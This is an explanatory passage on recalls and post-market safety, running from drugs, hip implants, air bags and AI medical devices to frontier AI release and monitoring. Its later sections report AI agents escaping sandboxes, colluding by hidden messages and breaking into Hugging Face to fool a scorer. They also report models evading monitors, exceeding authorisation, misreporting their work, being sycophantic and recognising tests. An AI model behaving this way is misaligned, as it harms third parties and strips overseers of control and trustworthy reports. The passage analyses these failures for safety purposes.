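Countries often disagreed about which products to withdraw. Regulators or companies withdrew 43 of the products worldwide and 179 in only one country. African countries together withdrew 63 products, while a similar number of European countries withdrew 309. Many African regulators have few staff and little monitoring, so harmful drugs probably stay on sale there longer. But Onakpoya and colleagues didn't know where each drug had been on sale, and a country cannot withdraw a drug that it never approved. *Withdrawn medicines included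 in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examines drugs that were withdrawn in some countries but remain on other countries' official lists of essential medicines.

### Hips that surgeons cannot simply take back

A recall ends the harm only if the maker can find the product, users can stop using it, a substitute is available, and the damage stops when use stops. Rofecoxib easily met the first three conditions. Merck told doctors to take patients off the drug, pharmacies stocked other painkillers, and patients could post their unused tablets to Indianapolis for a refund. Fortune's *Merck's $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement* (2007) reported that most of the science suggested the risk lasted only as long as the treatment, which would meet the fourth condition, but the follow-up of APPROVe a year later made that less certain.

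In August 2010 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR hip implants, which about 93,000 people worldwide had received. The implants' metal ball and socket shed particles of cobalt and chromium as they rubbed together, and in some patients these particles destroyed the muscle and bone around the joint. The FDA had cleared one version in 2005 without a clinical trial because it resembled implants already in use.

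Surgeons have to replace a small share of all artificial hips, so they could not judge the ASR hip's design from one failure, just as doctors could not judge rofecoxib from one heart attack. But national registries in Australia and in England and Wales recorded every hip and every repeat operation. Australia's registry showed a high failure rate from 2007, and DePuy stopped selling the implant there in December 2009. When DePuy announced the recall, it cited figures from the English and Welsh registry showing that 12% to 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. In 2013 the New York Times reported that an internal DePuy analysis had put the figure near 40%.

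The recall stopped surgeons from implanting more of these hips, but some patients already had them. Removing an implant requires another major operation on bone weakened by the first, with risks of infection and dislocation. According to the registry, most of the implants still worked after five years, so replacing them all at once would have harmed many people who were doing well. Doctors instead scanned patients' hips and measured the metal in their blood, much as they monitor lithium levels in people who take the drug. The British regulator advised further investigation if a patient's blood contained more than seven micrograms of cobalt or chromium per litre. Surgeons could use other types of hip in new operations, but people with damaged muscle and bone were still harmed after the implant was removed.

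### Takata's air bags

Takata, a Japanese company, made air bags whose inflators used ammonium nitrate to generate gas. After years of heat and humidity, the chemical could burn too fast in a crash and burst its metal container, firing fragments at the driver. An inflator ruptured in a Honda in 2004. Honda began a small recall of about 4,000 cars in 2008, and the first American death that investigators linked to the defect came in 2009. Takata did not agree to a national recall in the United States until 2015. The recall grew to about 67 million inflators, and the defect has killed at least 28 people there. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving car makers false test data.

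The defect took years to develop, so manufacturers built millions more cars with the same air bag inflator before anyone understood the danger. The failures were also correlated, because inflators of the same age in the same climate became dangerous at around the same time.

Car makers can't always reach the owners of recalled cars, even though each car has an identification number. Older cars change hands several times, and many letters go to people who have sold them. By the autumn of 2017, car makers had replaced fewer than half of the air bag inflators then under recall. In 2024 roughly six million vehicles in the United States still had a recalled inflator. An ordinary car recall there reaches about two-thirds of the vehicles within 18 months. The owners who never respond tend to have the oldest cars, which were the most dangerous ones in the inflator recall.

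Replacement inflators were also scarce, because other manufacturers could not make tens of millions at once. The road safety agency, NHTSA, therefore ranked cars by age and climate and sent parts to the hot, humid states first. Some drivers received a new Takata inflator of the same kind, which was safer only because it was newer, and had to come back later for another replacement. Most owners were still safer leaving the air bag on, because it was much more likely to save their life than to kill them. The exception was a group of Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003. Tests suggested that their inflators had up to a 50% chance of rupturing in a crash, and in 2016 NHTSA told owners not to drive these cars except to a dealer for repair.

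### Withdrawals that did harm

Pregnant women in the United States began taking Bendectin for morning sickness in 1956, and at the drug's peak perhaps a quarter of them used it. In the years after thalidomide, some parents whose children had birth defects sued the manufacturer, which stopped selling the drug in 1983 because of the cost of the lawsuits. About 3% of babies have a serious birth defect even when their mothers take no drugs, so if a quarter of the 3.6 million women who gave birth each year used Bendectin, about 27,000 of their babies would have had one each year even if the drug was harmless.

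Large studies found no increase in birth defects among the babies of women who had taken Bendectin. After its withdrawal in 1983, the rate of birth defects did not fall, but the rate of US hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy roughly doubled. Other changes in medical practice could explain part of that rise. In 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name.

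Regulators corrected the natalizumab decision much faster. Many people with multiple sclerosis asked for the drug back, because it prevented relapses better than the alternatives and they were willing to accept a risk of one in 1,000. FDA allowed it to return in June 2006, provided that every patient enrolled in a register and nurses checked for early signs of the infection before each infusion. Researchers later found that almost all the infections occurred in people who already carried a particular virus, and since 2012 doctors have had a blood test to identify the patients at greatest risk.

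## AI medical devices: drug-style safeguards applied to machine learning

Some medical software gives individual answers that nobody can fully explain. Regulators also require review of this software before sale, and they order or oversee recalls afterwards. Most of it uses machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in thousands of past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One program may mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, and another may warn nurses that a patient is likely to become seriously ill.

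### How the FDA clears a device

FDA lists three routes to the American market: 510(k) clearance, a De Novo request and premarket approval. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device, and the company must show that the device itself is safe and effective. For 510(k) clearance, the company need only show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA cleared one of DePuy's hip implants on that basis.

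Nearly all AI devices have been cleared through the 510(k) process, which does not require the company to follow new patients in a trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next. If nobody tested the first device properly, the second can still be cleared because it resembles the first, and the third because it resembles the second.

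FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of them used generative AI, which produces text or images. The true number is probably higher, because FDA finds the devices by searching its own summaries for AI-related terms, as IntuitionLabs notes. About three-quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology.

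Many of these devices have little clinical evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices that FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them and no such study for 218, and the information was missing for the other 180. A clinical study may only run the software on stored scans, which can show whether it finds tumours but not whether patients do better when doctors use it. Of the 1,357 cleared devices in the article mentioned above, researchers had tested only three for their effect on patients' outcomes.

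### Recalls and missing validation

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. Those devices had 182 recalls in all, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of the 182 recalls, 108 were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

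Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls suggest faults that better testing before sale might have found. But many AI devices were new, and any recall of a device cleared in 2023 had to happen early to be counted by November 2024, so the short follow-up may explain part of the difference.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company. They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Public companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more users could notice a fault.

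Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between recalls and missing evidence. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. After adjustment for other features, devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with no difference. Recalls were much more strongly linked to whether the device included hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. Some recalls of AI devices were therefore probably unrelated to the AI.

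The low overall recall rate is not good evidence that the devices are accurate. If a program fails to mark a tumour, a radiologist who also misses it has no reason to suspect the software, just as few doctors suspected rofecoxib when a patient had a heart attack. Hospitals can find such errors only by comparing the software's answers with what later happened to the patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

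Researchers made that comparison for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes, the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerted staff if the score was high. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it as part of that software. The case is therefore evidence about how prediction models behave in hospitals, not about FDA clearance.

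Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

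At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model caught 843 and missed 1,709, or 67%. Only about one alert in eight was right. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, which produces fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the model would also have missed more cases at a higher threshold, and its AUC would have been the same because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

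Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

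Accuracy also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports estimates of the first model's AUC ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Different definitions of sepsis may again explain some of that range. A later study avoided this problem by using one definition at four health systems.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It replaced the original formula, which had the same fixed weights everywhere, with a large set of decision trees that each hospital could adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65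 to 0.84 for the old one.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC of new version | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did worse at the two sites whose data came only from large referral hospitals, where patients have more complex conditions and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

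An alert can also become less reliable in a new hospital just because the disease is rarer there. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 6.4% of patients develop sepsis, 29% of its alerts are right, but that falls to 10% if only 1.8% of patients develop it, even though the model is just as good at telling patients with sepsis from those without.

Even the new version produced between 21 and 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

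### Frozen software and planned updates

The FDA used to require companies to keep an algorithm unchanged after approval (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*). Freezing the software ensures that hospitals use the version the company tested and prevents bad updates. But patients, treatments and equipment change, so a frozen model can become less accurate.

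A predetermined change control plan lets a company update its device without a new application for each change. In its original application, the company describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects on benefit and risk. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes once they pass the tests. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024), and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

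A hypothetical company might plan to retrain a program for reading chest X-rays every six months. If the original version found 90% of the tumours in a set of stored images, the plan could require each new version to find at least 89%. A version that failed would not be released to hospitals. Changing the program to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

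Approving a plan in advance resembles clearing part of a flight envelope, except that FDA has to judge whether the test will catch faults in a version that doesn't exist yet. If the image set contains 400 tumours and the software detects about 90% of them, the measured detection rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the company could not reliably detect a fall of one point. Comparing every update with the original version also prevents small declines from accumulating unnoticed. If each update only had to come within one point of the previous one, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 90% to 80% without any of them failing.

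### Watching for drift

When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the number of sepsis alerts rose by 43% although hospitals were still using the same model. Wong, Cao and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%.

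The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Switching off software is easier than removing a hip implant. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy during the surge, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were correct.

Hospitals can look for such changes with the control charts that factories use. Feng and colleagues describe three things to track:

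- The information that goes into the model, such as patients' ages and blood pressures. A hospital can chart this immediately, but a change in the patients does not always make the predictions worse.
- How often the predicted illness occurs. An increase may mean that the model's estimates of risk are now too low.
- The model's accuracy. This is the most direct check, but the hospital has to wait until it knows what happened to each patient.

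Charts of a model's input data can miss a serious problem. Suppose a model uses a patient's medicines to predict dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating it. The charts of patients and medicines may look much the same even though the link between medicines and low blood pressure has changed. Only a chart of the model's accuracy would show this.

Hospitals also have far fewer cases to chart than factories have parts. Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis a month and its model catches 60% of them. The monthly figure would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the lower three-sigma limit would be 39%. If the model's true rate fell to 50%, a Shewhart chart would take more than a year on average to signal the change, and a CUSUM chart about six months.

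### When a useful alert changes the outcome

If a model's warning leads doctors to prevent the predicted illness, the warning will look like a false alarm in the hospital's records. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would fall ill without treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and doctors treat everyone it flags.

| Share of flagged illness that treatment prevents | Patients who fall ill | Cases the model seems to catch | Alerts that seem right |
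|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 40% |
| Half | 60 | 67% | 20% |
| Nine-tenths | 28 | 29% | 4% |

A model can look worse as it helps more patients, even when it is just as good as before. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a model that did not change. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the share of cases the model seemed to catch was about 40% below its true value. A hospital that trusted such figures might switch off a model that was saving lives.

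One solution is to withhold the alerts from a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group. This gives a fair answer, but it is hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much illness the treatment prevented and adding it back:

true share of alerts that are right = observed share + (illness prevented / patients flagged)

In the middle row of the table, treatment prevented 40 cases among 200 flagged patients, so the corrected share is 20% + 20% = 40%. The correction worked in simulations. But in a real hospital it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient.

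Some figures need no correction, such as the illness rate among patients without an alert. In the example, 20 of these 800 patients fall ill whichever row applies, because the model did not change their treatment. A hospital can therefore track this rate, although it will also rise if patients in general become sicker.

Alerts can bias the figures in the other direction too. Researchers often identify sepsis from recorded orders for antibiotics and blood cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The alert then appears correct whether or not the patient had sepsis. In the 2026 comparison of Epic's models, Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after hospitals introduced the new version.

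A model can remain accurate while harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that offers radiotherapy only to the patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predicted survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They die sooner than before, which fits the model's predictions and improves its measured accuracy. Tracking accuracy would not reveal the harm, so the centre would have to compare patients' survival with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial.

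### The MASAI trial

Researchers in Sweden ran such a trial for breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening supported by AI. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

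The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result just met that test. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

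Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. Together with the interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, an increase of 29%. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a negative result.

The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer between screenings. Some of the other 65 might have appeared at the next screening, when they would have been larger. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Following the women through later screenings would help separate these explanations. The trial has not shown whether AI support reduces deaths.

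Even so, MASAI provides much better evidence than most AI devices have. It was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The researchers compared the whole method, including the radiologists' reactions to the software, with the one it would replace, so they did not have to correct for the effect of the software's advice.

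The trial enrolled its last women in December 2022, and the main result came out three years later. By then, a manufacturer that updates its software every year would be selling a version that nobody had tested in the trial. It could run each new version on the trial's stored mammograms, since researchers now know which of those women developed cancer. That would show whether the software still finds the same tumours, but not whether radiologists would respond to its advice in the same way.

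## Frontier AI models: staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

Unlike the software in the MASAI trial, which only looked for tumours in mammograms, a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no fixed job. People use the same model to edit spreadsheets, ask for advice about a marriage and look for security flaws in software, so its developer cannot test every use in advance. The developer also cannot deduce how the model will behave, because it consists of billions of numbers, called weights, set during training, and researchers can interpret only fragments of them. Developers therefore depend on empirical safeguards, most of which have counterparts in the earlier cases.

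### From testing to release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published many details of its procedure. Other large developers, such as Anthropic and Google, follow broadly similar steps.

| Step | What the developer does | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations before release | Runs the model on fixed sets of tasks and asks experts to provoke bad behaviour | Laboratory and animal studies of a drug |
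| Capability thresholds | Requires stronger safeguards once tests show a dangerous ability | Codes that demand more inspection of riskier vessels |
| Limited access | Gives the model to a small group first | First human doses, low-speed flights |
| Monitoring in use | Runs software that checks the model's work and can stop it | Alarms in the operating theatre |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back | Withdrawal of rofecoxib |

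According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of a model is first tested on mathematics, coding and conversation. Staff who know the intended behaviour well then talk to it. Safety tests can block a launch, and outside experts also try to make the most capable models do harm, which developers call red teaming. Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their ratings and usage with those of people using the old one.

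Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. This method, which is like running new software on stored mammograms, tests the model on realistic requests, but it cannot show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had written every reply.

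OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines capability thresholds, called High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in improving AI itself. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI may still release such a model if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

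OpenAI writes the thresholds in its safety framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework as one of its models approached the top cybersecurity level. ASME also revised its boiler code many times, but it could draw on decades of experience with vessels in service.

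### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

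The formal tests had not detected the problem, and OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The new version scored well on fixed sets of tasks, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none named sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it launched the update.

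The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it judged the model by the same kind of user rating that OpenAI had used to train it. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A model that had learned to please people would do well on the test, so OpenAI could not tell from good scores whether the model was helpful or flattering.

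OpenAI had also tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report an experiment that added the changes back one at a time.

The size of the release also mattered. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Suppose the update led one user in 100,000 into a seriously harmful decision. An A/B test with 100,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no such case, and ratings would probably not reveal one if it happened. Among 500 million users, there would be about 5,000 such cases.

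Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, planned an extra trial stage for volunteers, and said that faults in behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. The company's explanation is unusually frank, but outsiders had no data to check it against, and nobody counted how many people the update harmed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a safety test caused harm. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, to measure how well several models could attack software. It ran the models as agents, copies that can carry out long tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

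Some agents escaped their sandboxes through a service that supplied software to the sandboxes, and used the same service to leave messages for one another. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The model that did most of this was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

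OpenAI invited METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the answers, although news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal them.

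The reasoning the agents wrote as they worked shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had reached an answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the software worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work. Most were so long that other AI agents had to do much of the reading, often unreliably. The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July, so the account of what happened during training comes from OpenAI alone.

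OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes of the incident. The set of 898 problems included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up, and those that spent the most effort on a problem were responsible for most of the attack.

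Training had probably encouraged the behaviour too. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents probed the systems around them and sent each other forbidden messages more and more often, and some of this earned them higher scores. A control chart of how often they did either might have shown the rise, but OpenAI calculated these rates only after the break-in.

The test also ran without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its public models, because the company wanted to find out what the models could do without them. Unlike a boiler's water test, which removes most of the danger, this test relied on the sandbox alone to contain models with their full abilities.

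OpenAI later repeated parts of the test with its public set-up, and attempts to compromise other systems were more than 100 times rarer. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Because OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, the estimate is weaker evidence than a warning at the time would have been.

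People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May one team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software service and shut it down. The security team rebuilt it and removed the agents' access, but those in charge of the repair did not know about the messages, and the tests resumed. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible.

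Testing a few agents first would have limited the damage, as dosing one volunteer first would have done with TGN1412. But it might have missed the danger, because an agent working alone had no one to leave messages for, and the agents did things together that none could have done separately. Their messages also turned hundreds of separate tests into one large failure. Not every agent took part, and some wrote that the attack was wrong and left, so one copy's behaviour was a poor guide to what the others would do.

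### Pauses in training

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the prototype and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, until 28 August. New rules required software to monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

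On 20 September the new monitoring detected that a model in training had used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot on the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that an alert sounded after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, detection had taken eight days. But the model still reached the internet, and stopping the run took much longer than 30 minutes, though OpenAI may not have put the alert in its most severe class.

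OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company announced on 23 October that training had resumed without internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

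Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI, which was calling for shared limits on the most capable systems, complained that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing, without knowing whether they applied similar standards.

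Pausing stops new harm from the model in training and gives engineers time to repair the sandbox. It does little to reveal how the next model will behave, because finding out requires running it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that by late November staff at both companies were saying some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control, and some might never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general halt. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk, as OpenAI's unreleased prototype had already shown.

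### Releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity ability. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). When experts set the model to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

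OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Most users got a version that refuses advanced requests about hacking. The full abilities went first to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to give more defenders full access once it was confident that the model helped them without helping attackers too much.

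Staged release differs from the early phases of a drug trial, in which the volunteers bear the risk. A person who uses Astra to attack a hospital is in no danger from the model. Giving a small group access first therefore protects the public only if OpenAI chooses its members well and they keep their access secure.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals and on software that looks for misuse. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got past Astra would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and the software may catch those that the model does not refuse, but the company does not rely on refusals alone because the risk of one getting through is so high.

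OpenAI also monitors Astra while people use it. Software checks the model's written reasoning and its actions, and stops work that looks unauthorised. It also stops some legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. The safeguard depends on the reasoning being informative, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's. In tests, Astra models instructed to avoid the monitors sometimes succeeded.

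Two sets of tests gave conflicting results on whether Astra stays within its instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym problems and added tempting routes into the surrounding systems. Sol tried those routes in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security work. Without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people depend on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

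Both results may be accurate. OpenAI modelled its test on the July break-in, and it had worked to train that behaviour out of its models. AISI looked for a different kind of attack and counted completed attacks, so a more capable model would score higher even if it were no more inclined to start one. But skill alone cannot explain the AISI result, because Astra sometimes wrote that an action was outside the permitted scope and then took it anyway. Bridge engineers had a problem similar to the one with OpenAI's test when they checked new designs against the failures they already knew about.

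### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

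Jain said that a model that gives up easily on hard tasks is less useful, but one that persists is more likely to do something it should not, as the agents had done in July. In 2025 OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o despite doubts about its behaviour, but this time similar doubts stopped a release. The cancelled model was the successor to one already on sale, so customers lost only an improvement.

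On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. Both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

The tests found that both new models, when reporting on their work, left out obstacles they had met more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and that they were at first easier to trick into breaking their rules. OpenAI adjusted the refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1, so it is unclear why a related fault did not stop the release of GPT-6.2. The fault may have been smaller than in GPT-6.1, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not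 show whether it was.

On a test using browser flaws that became public between June and August 2026, the cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, ran its own code on the target in 50.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had first released this ability with great caution, but less than eleven weeks later it was available at a higher level in a model meant for everyday work. The staged release had given the company little time to learn from one model before releasing the next.

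### When a model recognises a test

Language models can recognise when they are being tested, although nobody programs them to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It matters most for tests of whether a model misbehaves, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass.

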